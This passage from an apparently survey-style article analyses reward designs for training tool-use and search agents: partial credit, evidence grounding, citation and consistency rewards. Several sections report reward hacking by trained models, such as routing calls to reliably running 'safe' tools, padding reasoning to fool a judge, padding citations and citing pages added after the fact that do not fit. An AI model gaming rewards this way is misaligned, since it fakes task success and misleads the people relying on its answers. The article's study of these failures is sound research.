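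Liu and colleagues compared all three designs on the same data, again with a 7-billion-parameter model. On API-Bank, a benchmark of tool-use dialogues, the all-or-nothing reward reached 60.5%, the ToolRL score 64.3% and the gated score 66.7%. When they also selected training tasks near the model's current ability, the figures rose to 64.8%, 65.3% and 72.2% respectively. The ToolRL score's lead over all-or-nothing shrank from nearly 4 points to 0.5. One explanation is that tasks of suitable difficulty produce fewer all-fail groups, where partial credit can help most. The gated score kept its lead, so the benefit of partial credit also depended on which parts were rewarded.

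### Credit without a reference path

The ToolRL score requires a reference call for every step, but longer tasks often have several correct solutions. For example, an agent asked for Japanese restaurants in San Diego rated above 4.2 can find the city's restaurants and then filter them by cuisine and rating in either order. If the reference filters by cuisine first, filtering by rating first scores 1.67 under the ToolRL formula, because two of the calls take their list from a different earlier step than in the reference. That is lower than the score for a train on the wrong day, even though the result is correct.

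*TIER* (Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues, 2026) computes its reward without reference calls. It checks the agent's calls against the tools' specifications, runs them and compares the final output with the expected answer.

| Level | What the program checks | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The output can be parsed | 0 or 1 |
| Tool names | Every tool named exists | 0 or 1 |
| Parameter names | They fit the specification; each mismatch costs 0.25 | 0 to 1 |
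| Data types | They fit the specification; each mismatch costs 0.25 | 0 to 1 |
| Execution | Every call runs without error | 0 or 1 |
| Answer | The final output is correct | 0 or 5 |

The sum is then scaled to between 0 and 1. Output that can't be parsed scores zero at every level, and an invented tool name loses all three points for names, parameters and types. Execution is scored all or nothing because a failed call usually makes the later calls that depend on it useless. The answer has a weight of five because, with lower weights, the model learned to produce valid calls that ran but gave wrong answers, and then stopped improving.

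Kulkarni and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 944 tasks from DepthBench, a benchmark they built with 163 working tools, and tested it on 766 tasks that used different tools. To find out which components mattered, they removed the execution check, the specification checks (tool names, parameter names and data types) or both, and rescaled the remaining weights so that the maximum stayed at 1.

| Reward | Overall | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | 6 steps |
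|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format and answer only | 66.2% | 94.4% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With execution, no specification checks | 63.6% | 87.3% | 12.6% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0% | 0% |
| With specification checks, no execution | 71.3% | 95.2% | 14.7% | 20.0% | 22.2% | 0% | 0% |
| All components | 98.6% | 99.4% | 97.9% | 100% | 93.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| ToolRL score | 67.5% | 90.0% | 14.7% | 17.3% | 24.4% | 0% | 0% |
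| No training, three examples in the prompt | 79.6% | 85.3% | 72.1% | 59.6% | 69.6% | 57.5% | 50.3% |

Without examples in its prompt, the untrained model solved no task of two or more steps, so under an outcome reward most groups would have contained only failed attempts. With three examples, the same model solved half of the six-step tasks. It could already combine calls to some extent, but training with the simpler rewards did not bring out this ability.

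The jump from 0% to 90% is surprisingly large for a component worth one point in ten. A right answer nearly always requires successful execution, so the execution point mainly distinguishes among wrong answers. Kulkarni and colleagues argue that every component is necessary because training with the reduced rewards levelled off early. But standard GRPO with the full reward also levelled off, between about steps 100 and 350, and improved sharply only after step 400. A plateau is therefore weak evidence that more training with the same reward would not help. There is stronger evidence that the full reward works, since three training algorithms all reached between 93% and 99% with it.

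Adding the execution check without the specification checks made the model worse on one-step tasks. Kulkarni and colleagues read the rollouts every 100 steps and found that the model had learned to send most requests to a small set of "safe" tools that ran reliably whatever the user had asked. The model therefore earned the execution point while giving wrong answers. Their explanation is that the specification checks teach the model to distinguish between tools. This is incomplete, because a call to a safe tool can also satisfy that tool's specification. The checks confirm that the tool exists and that the call matches its specification, and only the answer component depends on whether the tool suits the request.

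The advantage was much smaller outside DepthBench. On the Berkeley leaderboard, the model trained with the full reward scored 68.9%, compared with 66.3% for the model trained with only the format and answer rewards and 64.3% for the untrained model. Training with the ToolRL score lowered accuracy to 37.3%. Qian and colleagues had improved a similar-sized model with that score on their own training data, so the drop may depend on the training tasks as well as the formula. The full reward also requires the agent to run its calls during training, which is harmless with simulated tools but could lead to real purchases with a tool that buys train tickets.

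### The right tool in the wrong language

*When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (Chauhan, Butler and colleagues, 2026) uses partial credit to target one specific error. For example, a user asks in Spanish for gluten-free bread, and the model calls the right ordering tool but enters "gluten-free bread" where the system expects "pan sin gluten". An ordinary accuracy score does not distinguish this from any other failed call. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B on Spanish requests with three rewards of increasing detail.

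| The model's output | Sparse | Stepwise | Per argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| No call where one was needed | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong tool | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Right tool, argument missing | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All arguments present, all in the wrong language | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right language throughout, wrong content | −1 | 1.5 | up to 2.5 |
| Entirely correct | 2 | 2 | up to 2.5 |
| **Result:** arguments in the right language | 61.3% | 72.2% | 74.0% |
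| **Result:** whole call correct | 43.3% | 51.0% | 55.3% |

Before training, the model used the right language in 52.3% of cases and got the whole call right in 32.3%. The stepwise reward brought the largest gain in language. Chauhan and colleagues attribute this to its finer steps, but the sparse reward also scores a call in the right language with a wrong value (−1) below a call in the wrong language (0), and some of the improvement may come from correcting that order.

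Scoring each argument separately mainly helped with calls that were partly right. In one example with four text arguments, one output had a single argument in the right language and another had three. The stepwise reward gave both 1.5, while the per-argument reward gave them 1.375 and 2.125. The judge for this reward checks only language, so a Spanish order for the wrong food can get the full score. The model doesn't seem to have exploited this, since about 19% of its calls had the right language but were still wrong, close to the 18% under the sparse reward.

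Training the model to imitate correct calls worked better than any of the three rewards. At its best checkpoint, the imitation-trained model got 67.4% of calls entirely right, but its accuracy on English mathematics problems fell from 70.8% to 62.2%. GRPO left mathematics accuracy almost unchanged. The size of GRPO's gains is uncertain, because another comparison in the paper gives 66.9% rather than 55.3% for GRPO with the per-argument reward.

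### What a near miss contains

A search agent has no reference calls to match, but its training questions often come with usable intermediate facts. Developers commonly generate hard questions by replacing the names in simple ones with descriptions. For example, "Who directed *Titanic*?" becomes "Who directed the 1997 film whose star won an Oscar for *The Revenant*?" The hidden names, called entities, are known when the question is generated, but training normally discards them.

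Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) use these entities for partial credit in *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-Grained Search Agent Supervision*. They argue that an agent that identifies Leonardo DiCaprio and *Titanic* but names the wrong director has got most of the steps right, and that penalizing it like a complete failure discourages those steps. To test whether mentioning these entities correlates with success, they sampled eight rollouts per question from a 7-billion-parameter agent. Correct rollouts mentioned more of the entities than wrong ones on 1,939 questions, and fewer on 487.

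Their method, E-GRPO, sets the reward of rollout $i$ as

$$R_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ \alpha\,\hat\gamma_i & \text{if it is wrong} \\ 0 & \text{if the format is broken or the rollout too long} \end{cases}$$

Here $\hat\gamma_i$ is the share of entities that the agent names in its reasoning, divided by the highest share in the group, and $\alpha$ is 0.3. In the Palme d'Or example, the entities are *Marty* and Delbert Mann. The Wrong Mann rollout named both, so it earns 0.3, while the Wrong prize rollout named neither and earns 0. If the group also contains two correct rollouts, the advantages of these two wrong ones are −0.63 and −1.31, whereas the outcome reward gave both −1. The update still discourages the Wrong Mann rollout, but about half as strongly as the Wrong prize rollout.

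In a group where every rollout fails, however, the near miss gets a positive advantage. Whether any wrong answer should get one is a question about how to combine components. Because each rollout's share of entities is divided by the group's best share, a rollout that finds one entity out of five can earn the full 0.3 if the others find none.

The program searches only the agent's own reasoning for exact names. Search results often contain entities the agent overlooks, so counting matches there would reward it for facts it never used. Zhao and colleagues first tried a language model as the matcher, but the agent learned to earn credit by padding its reasoning with plausible phrases that didn't name the entities.

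The comparison with GRPO used the same training questions, and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model graded the answers.

| Test | Agent | GRPO | E-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven question-answering sets, average | 7B | 61.4% | 64.2% |
| GAIA | 7B | 33.0% | 36.9% |
| BrowseComp | 7B | 6.3% | 9.3% |
| GAIA | 30B | 47.6% | 48.5% |
| BrowseComp | 30B | 12.3% | 12.9% |

GAIA and BrowseComp require long searches. The gains are consistent but small for the larger agent. On GAIA's 103 questions, a gain of 0.9 points is about one more correct answer. The 30B agent also made fewer tool calls during training with E-GRPO than with GRPO, so it was not collecting entities by searching more. Later work on citation rewards uses E-GRPO as a baseline.

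As Zhao and colleagues raised the bonus size $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.3, the 7B agent improved on all four long-search benchmarks. At 0.5, it did worse than plain GRPO on two of them and no better on BrowseComp, even though a wrong answer could still earn at most half as much as a right one.

### When the agent earns credit for activity

Partial credit can separate failures by how far the agent got. It can distinguish unparsable output from a wrong tool, a wrong tool from a wrong value, and a search that made little progress from one that failed at the last step. It does much less to separate right answers by how the agent reached them. Under E-GRPO, the agent that guesses from the film's country still gets a reward of 1, the same as the agent that looks up the director's birthplace.

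Splitting the score becomes harmful when the agent can earn part of it without getting closer to the answer, as with the safe tools. *OpenReward* (2025) reports a similar case with a model that uses tools to judge long answers. The reward for choosing the right tool normally counted only when the final judgment was correct. Without that condition, the model searched excessively. With no tool reward at all, it searched too little and its accuracy fell.

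A tool-use bonus given only for correct answers can still reward calls that contributed nothing to the answer. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) added a bonus of 0.1 when the model answered correctly and used a tool for zooming into images. The model then called the tool more often both where it helped and where it did harm, including on questions the model could already answer without it.

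A more direct remedy is to check what each call achieved. In *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026), rewarding calls just for matching a relevant goal led to 5.36 calls per question, and average accuracy on search tasks fell sharply to 34.6%. With the full reward, which also required calls to obtain needed information and discouraged repeated goals, the agent made 1.55 calls per question.

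## Does rewarding evidence make an agent rely on its evidence?

Checking what each tool call achieved stops an agent from earning credit just for making calls, but it doesn't show whether the agent based its answer on what it found. One design for a grounding component uses a small classifier to compare the agent's reasoning with each source. Another has a judge check a chain of cited facts. Both make the agent's output better supported, but an agent can find support without relying on it, because it can look for a page that agrees with what it already believes.

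### Scoring the reasoning against each source

Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenceRL*, use an entailment model, a classifier that reads two texts and estimates how likely the first is to imply or contradict the second. Here the first text is a source $p$, and the second is the model's written reasoning $r$. The support from one source is

$$\Delta(p,r) = P(\text{entail}\mid p,r) - P(\text{contradict}\mid p,r)$$

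which runs from −1 for clear contradiction to 1 for clear support.

In their main task, the model reads the file of an intensive-care patient and lists five likely heart conditions, with reasons for each. A whole file is too long for the classifier, and the relevant passage would get lost in it. Each source therefore combines the patient's complaint and history with just one further section, such as the imaging report, or with one retrieved medical text. The grounding score is the value furthest from zero:

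$$g(r) = \Delta(p^*,r), \qquad p^* = \arg\max_p |\Delta(p,r)|$$

Suppose the imaging report gives +0.9, the physical examination −0.7 and the heart tracing +0.1. The score is +0.9, and the conflicting examination result does not change it. Averaging the three would give +0.1.

The full reward is

$$R = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{correct}} + 2\cdot\frac{g+1}{2}$$

where the fraction rescales grounding to between 0 and 1. Tamo and colleagues gave it twice the weight of the other components because grounding was their main aim. They did not gate it on correctness, so a wrong diagnosis with well-supported reasoning earns as much for grounding as a right one.

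The second task uses multiple-choice questions from the US bar examination. For this task, the classifier compares each sentence of the reasoning with the legal passage that determines the answer, and the score is the average over sentences.

### More support for right and wrong answers

The largest gains came on the cardiac task, which had 3,700 patients for training and 1,000 for testing. Llama-3.2-3B's F1 score on its top three diagnoses rose from 37.0 to 54.5. (F1 combines the share of its diagnoses that are right with the share of the patient's conditions that they cover.) The share of diagnoses that were both right and supported rose from 31.8% to 61.6%, and the share that were wrong and contradicted the file fell from 11.6% to 2.4%.

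Most of the accuracy gain did not come from the grounding component. Tamo and colleagues also trained three models without it. The table gives F1, followed by average grounding on a scale from −100 to 100.

| Model | Untrained | Correctness and format | Grounding added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 37.0 / 45.3 | 57.5 / 56.4 | 54.5 / 77.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 44.2 / 34.3 | 49.7 / 39.4 | 46.8 / 54.0 |
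| Gemma-3-12B | 46.5 / 21.5 | 54.2 / 25.8 | 49.3 / 38.0 |

Rewarding correctness alone gave the best diagnoses and improved grounding a little. Adding the grounding component improved grounding much more but lowered F1 by about 3 to 5 points.

An ungated grounding reward could also produce more wrong answers with convincing support. Tamo and colleagues sort every answer by correctness and by support. They do not list well-supported errors separately, but subtracting the published categories from 100% gives their share. The table compares each model before and after training.

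| Task and model | Wrong but well supported, share of all answers | Share of wrong answers that are well supported | Share of well-supported answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac, Llama-3.2-3B | 33.9% → 24.0% | 60% → 81% | 48% → 72% |
| Cardiac, Llama-3.1-8B | 23.2% → 19.0% | 45% → 70% | 54% → 74% |
| Cardiac, Gemma-3-4B | 23.4% → 29.3% | 50% → 66% | 60% → 59% |
| Cardiac, Gemma-3-12B | 21.1% → 23.9% | 47% → 56% | 60% → 61% |
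| Cardiac, Gemma-3-27B | 23.2% → 23.1% | 61% → 65% | 63% → 66% |
| Legal, Llama-3.2-3B | 15.3% → 20.4% | 27% → 41% | 47% → 56% |
| Legal, Llama-3.1-8B | 6.8% → 22.2% | 16% → 57% | 73% → 65% |
| Legal, Gemma-3-4B | 18.8% → 21.4% | 36% → 42% | 51% → 55% |
| Legal, Gemma-3-12B | 17.1% → 23.1% | 43% → 59% | 57% → 62% |

Well-supported errors became less common in the two Llama models on the cardiac task, where accuracy improved most. They became more common in all four legal models and in two of the three Gemma models on the cardiac task. In every case, a larger share of the errors that remained after training had good support, so weak support became less useful as a warning of error. However, the last column shows that a well-supported answer was more likely to be right after training than before in seven of the nine cases.

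The biggest change, for Llama-3.1-8B on the legal task, involves few questions. The paper reports 173 legal test questions, but its percentages all match fractions of 117. If there were 117 questions, well-supported errors rose from 8 to 26. The legal baseline also answered without retrieved passages, but the classifier scored its reasoning against one, so some of the baseline's poor grounding may come from not having seen the passage.

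A comparison method went further in the same direction by training each model only to prefer well-grounded outputs over poorly grounded ones, regardless of correctness. Llama-3.2-3B's F1 on the cardiac task rose only slightly, from 37.0 to 38.7, while its well-supported errors, calculated by the same subtraction, rose from 33.9% to 39.2%.

### One classifier for training and testing

The same classifier supplied the training reward and measured grounding at test time, so a model could have raised its test score by learning to write in a way the classifier tends to accept. Tamo and colleagues checked the cardiac results with a second entailment model. Training raised the share of diagnoses that were both correct and supported by 5.3 to 29.8 points under the original classifier and by 1.0 to 16.0 points under the second, depending on which model was trained.

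The researchers attribute the smaller gains to the second classifier's lack of biomedical training. The same pattern would appear if the models had partly adapted to the first classifier. But all five models improved under both classifiers, so adaptation is unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

One patient's case shows that the score depends on more than whether the cited facts are in the file. The patient had chest pain, a raised level of troponin (a protein that signals heart damage) and an abnormal stress test. The EvidenceRL model used these findings to argue for poor blood flow to the heart, and its reasoning scored +0.93. A model trained by imitation used the same troponin level and the same kind of stress-test finding to argue for a heart attack. Its reasoning scored −0.35, although the patient's recorded diagnoses included an acute heart attack.

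### Checking a chain of cited facts

An entailment score suits a model that receives its evidence in the prompt. A search agent chooses its own sources, and its answer may depend on several facts from different pages. Zhang, Lv and colleagues designed Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR) for this case. Before training, a language model splits each question into single facts, with placeholders for the names the agent has to find. The Palme d'Or question becomes:

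1. [Film] was the first film to win the Palme d'Or.
2. [Director] directed [film].
3. [Director] was born in [country].

After each rollout, a judge looks for the missing names in the agent's final response. A fact can count only if the response explicitly gives every name in it. The judge then fills in the names and decides whether the cited pages support the fact, using only the text the agent retrieved from those pages during the rollout. Finally, a program links facts that share a name and keeps those that connect to the agent's answer. The rubric score $R_r$ is the share of all facts that pass the three checks.

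CaRR needs only the question, the agent's response and the retrieved text, whereas E-GRPO needs the reference names of the hidden entities.

Zhang and colleagues combine this score with the outcome reward $R_o$ in a method they call C-GRPO:

$$R_i = (1-\alpha)R_o + \alpha R_o \hat{R}_r, \qquad \alpha = 0.3$$

Here $\hat{R}_r$ is the rubric score divided by the highest in the group. A wrong answer always gets 0, and a right answer gets between 0.7 and 1. The table applies the formula to four rollouts, three of which reach the right answer.

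| Rollout | Facts that pass | Reward | Advantage, outcome only | Advantage, C-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full search, every fact cited | 3 of 3 | 1.0 | +0.58 | +0.90 |
| Full search, no citation for the prize | 2 of 3 | 0.9 | +0.58 | +0.64 |
| Guess from the film's country | 0 of 3 | 0.7 | +0.58 | +0.13 |
| Wrong Mann, answers "Germany" | 0 of 3 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.66 |

The guess gets no credit for the first fact, even if the agent cites a page showing that *Marty* won the prize. The agent never named the director, so nothing connects the film to the answer "United States". The update still makes the guess slightly more likely, because its reward of 0.7 is above the group's average of 0.65.

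C-GRPO discourages the guess only when the average exceeds 0.7. If the fourth rollout had also done the full search with every citation, the average would be 0.9 and the guess would have an advantage of −1.63. An outcome reward would score all four right answers the same, so C-GRPO improves on it most for questions the agent has nearly mastered.

### What changed in the search agents

Zhang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, on 2,234 multi-step questions. Both had first learned to search by imitating 832 successful rollouts from a larger model. The agents could use up to 64,000 tokens per rollout in training, and either 64,000 or 128,000 in testing. The table gives average accuracy over four search benchmarks, as graded by GPT-5-Chat.

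| Training | 4B, 64,000 tokens | 4B, 128,000 | 30B, 64,000 | 30B, 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 22.8% | 30.3% | 29.3% | 37.6% |
| GRPO, outcome only | 27.8% | 28.7% | 35.6% | 37.0% |
| E-GRPO | 28.5% | 30.5% | 33.7% | 38.4% |
| C-GRPO | 32.8% | 36.6% | 38.2% | 43.0% |

C-GRPO beat outcome-only GRPO on all four benchmarks at both model sizes. Its average lead at 64,000 tokens was about 5 points for the smaller model and 2.6 for the larger one. At 128,000 tokens, the leads grew to about 8 and 6 points. Outcome-only training left both agents slightly worse than imitation alone at the larger budget. These agents had learned to do well within the token limit used in training and gained little from extra tokens.

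The number of tool calls may explain this. It fell early in training under both rewards, as the agents learned to finish before running out of tokens. Under the outcome reward it then rose briefly and fell again, while under C-GRPO it kept rising. The extra searching did not lower accuracy on the training questions, which was slightly higher under C-GRPO.

One training question shows the difference. It describes a charity, a hospital, a city, a bus depot and a highway, then asks who took over a scenic road in the early 1970s. The 30B agent trained with outcome rewards considered Ottawa and St. Paul but never identified the city. It decided that it could cite the road's transfer, "which is the core", and gave the right answer after 21 rounds. The C-GRPO agent took 41 rounds. It worked out that the city was Kingston, Ontario, and cited pages for the charity, the hospital, the depot and the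 road.

Zhang and colleagues also counted how many facts passed each check on BrowseComp questions that all the 30B agents solved within 64,000 tokens. These questions contained 10.1 facts on average.

| 30B agent | Pages cited | Facts fully named | Also supported | Also connected to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.8 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| GRPO, outcome only | 3.5 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
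| C-GRPO | 4.3 | 8.2 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

Every count fell under outcome-only training and rose under C-GRPO, though even the C-GRPO agent established only about half the facts. The rise is partly expected, because C-GRPO's reward was built on these same checks. The accuracy gains are stronger evidence, because the benchmarks grade only the final answer.

The agents also improved at a task without short reference answers. On DeepResearch Bench, where Gemini 2.5 Pro grades long research reports, the 30B model scored 37.5 after imitation, 39.3 after outcome-only training and 42.0 after C-GRPO.

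In a manual review of ten rollouts from the imitation-trained 30B agent, people agreed with 97.7% of the judge's decisions about names and 95.1% of its decisions about support. The judge's error rate could be higher on responses from a policy trained for hundreds of updates to satisfy it.

### Which parts of the reward mattered

Zhang and colleagues trained more versions of the 4B agent, each with a different rubric weight or one part of the design removed. All results use 128,000 tokens.

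| Version | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 0 (GRPO) | 14.7% | 17.5% | 41.3% | 41.1% | 28.7% |
| Weight 0.1 | 13.0% | 18.0% | 46.0% | 46.3% | 30.8% |
| Weight 0.3 (standard) | 17.5% | 24.7% | 54.0% | 50.2% | 36.6% |
| Weight 0.5 | 17.0% | 20.8% | 49.3% | 42.4% | 32.4% |
| 0.3, no check for names | 16.5% | 23.2% | 50.7% | 46.6% | 34.3% |
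| 0.3, no check for connection | 15.1% | 20.8% | 47.7% | 44.0% | 31.9% |
| 0.3, wrong answers also rewarded | 13.3% | 14.0% | 40.3% | 40.8% | 27.1% |

A weight of 0.3 gave the best result on every benchmark. At 0.5, most of the gain on GAIA disappeared, even though a wrong answer still earned nothing. Zhang and colleagues think the larger weight distracted the agent from finding the right answer. The formula makes this possible, because at 0.5 a correct answer with no established facts earns only half as much as one with the group's best citations. Compared with a smaller weight, this gives the agent more reason to document answers it can already find and less reason to find new ones.

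Without the check for connection, the agent learned to hack the reward by finding names that fitted single facts but had nothing to do with its answer. For the Palme d'Or question, an agent could name any film and its actual director, cite a page that confirms the pairing, and earn credit for the second fact. The connection check withholds this credit unless the facts lead to the agent's answer. Dropping the check for names did less damage. In that version, the judge decided directly which facts the response had supported.

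The worst version also gave the rubric reward to wrong answers. It scored below plain GRPO on all four benchmarks and below the imitation-trained model it started from. The Wrong prize rollout from the earlier example shows how this can happen. An agent that mistakes *Gate of Hell* for the first Palme d'Or winner can cite sound pages for who directed that film and where he was born. Two of the three facts pass and connect to its answer, "Japan", so it earns some rubric reward. If the other rollouts in its group earn nothing, the update reinforces this wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues report that such groups were common early in training, when few rollouts succeeded and many ran over the length limit.

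### Penalties for padding

A reward for supported claims also gives an agent a reason to cite as many pages as possible. If support from any cited page counts, an extra citation can raise the reward but never lower it. CaRR limits this by reading at most 20 cited pages per response, but the 30B agents cited about four, so they could still cite many more.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, subtract a penalty instead. They trained a 7-billion-parameter search agent that may decline to answer, and a judge scores its citations in two ways. Coverage is the share of the necessary facts that the cited passages contain. Redundancy depends on how many citations are irrelevant or repeat one another, with penalties rising in steps from 0 for a clean list to 1 when more than half are superfluous. The advantage is

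$$A = 2\,\mathrm{Wh}(R) + 3\,\mathrm{Wh}(R_{\text{cov}}) - \mathrm{Wh}(R_{\text{red}})$$

where $R$ is the reward for answering or declining, and $\mathrm{Wh}$ applies GRPO's normalization to each component separately.

This penalty works well between answers with equal coverage, but less well when padding picks up an additional fact. Suppose four rollouts all answer correctly. Three of them each cite two of the three necessary facts and nothing else, while the fourth cites everything it retrieved, including all three necessary facts. The padded answer scores +1.73 on coverage and +1.73 on redundancy, for a total advantage of 3 × 1.73 − 1.73 = +3.46. The other three each get −1.15, so the update encourages padding.

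Neither citation term depends on the answer being correct, so a wrong answer can still earn reward for good coverage. The main experiments vary how the agent is rewarded for declining, so they cannot show how much the redundancy penalty contributed.

A measure that includes precision discourages padding without a separate penalty. In *ClueWeaver*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to find relevant passages in novels and used F1 to compare the paragraphs it cited with reference paragraphs. An answer that cites only the three correct paragraphs scores 1. An answer that cites fifteen, including those three, has full recall but only 20% precision, so its F1 is 0.33. A further bonus favors short lists of relevant paragraphs.

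Accuracy on questions about detective novels fell from 55.8% to 49.0% when this passage finder was not trained with reinforcement learning. The comparison removes the finder's whole reward, so it does not isolate the effect of the citation score. The method also requires someone to mark the right paragraphs in advance, which is rarely possible on the open web.

### Penalties for answering without looking

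Some questions have answers that a model can recall or guess. Wang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *VIDEOGYM*, trained an 8-billion-parameter agent to answer multiple-choice questions about long videos, and they reduce the reward for a right answer if the agent never searched the video:

$$R = \rho\,\bigl(1 + 0.3\,b - 0.2\,z\bigr) - 0.3\,c$$

In this formula, $\rho$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The evidence bonus $b$ is the share of searches whose results match the content of the correct option, $z$ is 1 if the agent did not search, and $c$ measures wasted effort. Before the deduction for wasted effort, a right answer without a search earns 0.8, and a right answer where every search found matching content earns 1.3. Wrong answers earn no bonus.

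An agent can avoid the penalty with a single pointless search. Even if the search finds nothing relevant, $b$ is 0 and the reward is about 1.0 instead of 0.8. Wang and colleagues allow ten turns, and if they normalize by that limit, the extra turn lowers the reward by only about 0.006. The bonus gives the agent a better reason to search well, but a match with the right option is weak proof because a caption can mention the right object without settling the question.

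People checked this more carefully on 160 test questions by comparing what the agents had retrieved with the original videos. The better of two agents answered 69.4% of the questions correctly and had enough evidence for 83.1%. It did both on 67.5%, so nearly all its correct answers came with enough evidence. On about one question in six, it had enough evidence but still answered wrongly. Both agents trained with the same reward and differed in which questions they practiced on, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the bonus or the penalty.

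Other rewards discourage searching. *SAAS* (2026) classifies some questions as needing no search and, when the answer to one of them is fully correct, deducts a fixed amount for every search. On the remaining questions, it penalizes only searches beyond the smallest number that led to a right answer in the group of attempts at the same question. This saves time, but it also teaches the agent to answer from memory whenever memory is good enough. A designer who wants a source for every claim has to accept some searches for answers the agent could have given without them.

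### Citations added after the fact

Suppose the agent already remembers that Delbert Mann was born in Kansas. It settles on "United States", then looks for a biography to cite. Every fact in the chain passes CaRR's checks, even though the biography didn't influence the answer. Following Wallat and colleagues, *Cited but Unused* (2026) calls a citation correct if the cited passage implies the claim, and faithful only if the passage also influenced the claim. A test of support doesn't distinguish faithful citations from those that are only correct, because both pass.

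CaRR's examples include a rollout in which the agent treats citation as a separate, final task. A BrowseComp question asks about a journalist who got help with a novel from a spy, and gives many details about the spy and her husband. After 54 rounds, the 30B C-GRPO agent went through the details one by one and picked a page for each. According to the question, the husband had blown his cover to a group of foreign officers, but the page it picked for this detail described a meeting with an old acquaintance. The agent noticed the difference, wrote "but we can cite that", and counted the detail as confirmed. Its answer was right, and it had probably learned the names through its searches, but by that point it was looking for pages to fit its conclusion.

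Training on right answers doesn't seem to reduce the problem. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compares three search agents with their base models on four datasets. The base models also add citations after the fact, so the relevant figure is how much training changes the rate. In eleven of the twelve comparisons, the change was statistically indistinguishable from zero, though several estimates are too imprecise to rule out a shift of a few points. In the twelfth, reinforcement learning raised the rate by 3.0 points.

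R-Search is the most relevant agent here because its reward includes an evidence component. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025), a separate model answers the question from the evidence the agent collected, and the reward measures how well that answer matches the reference answer. This tests whether the evidence is sufficient, so an agent that already knows the answer can earn the full reward by collecting sufficient evidence without relying on it.

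The other designs share this weakness to different degrees. VideoGym penalizes an agent that never searches, and CaRR gives no credit for a page the agent never retrieved, but neither can detect an agent that settles on an answer before searching. In EvidenceRL's cardiac task, the model is unlikely to have memorized the patient's test results, so the specific findings it cites have to come from the file. It could still guess the diagnosis from the main complaint and then select findings that fit. Tamo and colleagues report a measure called "faithfulness", but it is the share of correct answers with well-supported reasoning, so it does not show whether the model relied on the evidence.

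To detect reliance, a designer has to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes with it. *Cited but Unused* does this by replacing a value in the retrieved passages with a false one. None of the rewards described here includes such a test. EvidenceRL and CaRR lead agents to produce better-supported output, and CaRR also leads them to search more thoroughly, but these gains do not show that agents rely on the evidence.

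A citation added afterwards is still useful to a reader who checks the cited page, as long as the page supports the claim. The risk is greater when the source and the model's memory disagree, for example because a law has changed or a patient's results are unusual. An agent that relies on the source will then change its answer, but one that relies on memory may keep searching until it finds a page that agrees with what it remembers.

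## What does a consistency reward make consistent?

An agent can cite a page that supports its answer without having based the answer on that page. Consistency rewards have a similar problem, because parts of an output can agree and still all be wrong. Papers use "consistency" for at least four kinds of agreement.

| What should agree | A failure on the Palme d'Or question |
|---|---|
| The reasoning and the answer | The agent reasons that the director was born in Kansas, then answers "Germany" |
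| The answers to different wordings | The agent answers "United States", but says "Japan" when the question asks for the director's native country |
| The reasoning in separate rollouts | Three rollouts look up the director, and a fourth guesses from the film's country |
| The language of the reasoning and of the user | A Greek user gets reasoning in English |

Most of the experiments on these rewards used models that answer in one pass, without tools, so they are indirect evidence about search agents.

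### Does the reasoning lead to the answer?

In *GRPO-CARE*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to watch first-person videos of everyday tasks and choose the next action from a list. In one golf video, a model trained with outcome rewards reasoned that the player should move the ball to the tee, then answered "hit ball with club". GPT-4.1 judged that the reasoning sufficiently supported the answer in only 57.9% of this model's outputs.

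GRPO-CARE adds a bonus for reasoning that makes the right answer predictable. A slowly changing copy of the policy, called the reference model, measures this. Training works as follows:

1. The policy produces a group of rollouts for one question, and a program scores their answers and format.
2. Rollouts that score at least the group's average accuracy compete for the bonus. If answers are simply right or wrong, only correct rollouts compete.
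3. The reference model reads the question $x$ and a rollout's reasoning $\tau$. It then gives a probability for each token of the rollout's answer $a$, and the average is the likelihood

$$p = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{i} \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i \mid x, \tau, a_{<i})$$

4. The program caps $p$ at 0.95, so the policy gains nothing by pushing it higher. A rollout earns the bonus if its capped likelihood is at least the competitors' average minus 0.01.
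5. The bonus is 0.5, on top of 1 for the right answer. GRPO normalizes the totals and updates the policy, without the usual penalty for moving away from a reference copy.
6. Every ten steps, the reference model's parameters move 0.5% of the way toward the policy's.

The table below shows an invented group of four rollouts for the golf video, assuming that "hit ball" is right. It leaves out the format reward because all four have the correct format.

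| The reasoning concludes | Answer | Likelihood | Reward | Advantage, outcome only | Advantage, GRPO-CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ball is on the tee, so hit it | Hit ball | 0.97, capped at 0.95 | 1.5 | +0.58 | +0.82 |
| The player is ready to swing | Hit ball | 0.90 | 1.5 | +0.58 | +0.82 |
| Move the ball to the tee | Hit ball | 0.55 | 1 | +0.58 | 0 |
| Move the ball to the tee | Move ball | Not measured | 0 | −1.73 | −1.63 |

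The third rollout contradicts itself, and the update no longer reinforces it. The fourth rollout's answer matches its reasoning, but it gets no bonus because the answer is wrong.

Chen and colleagues compared several versions. The easiest test questions resemble the training videos, and the hardest involve new places and new kinds of task.

| Training | Accuracy, easiest | Accuracy, hardest | Consistency |
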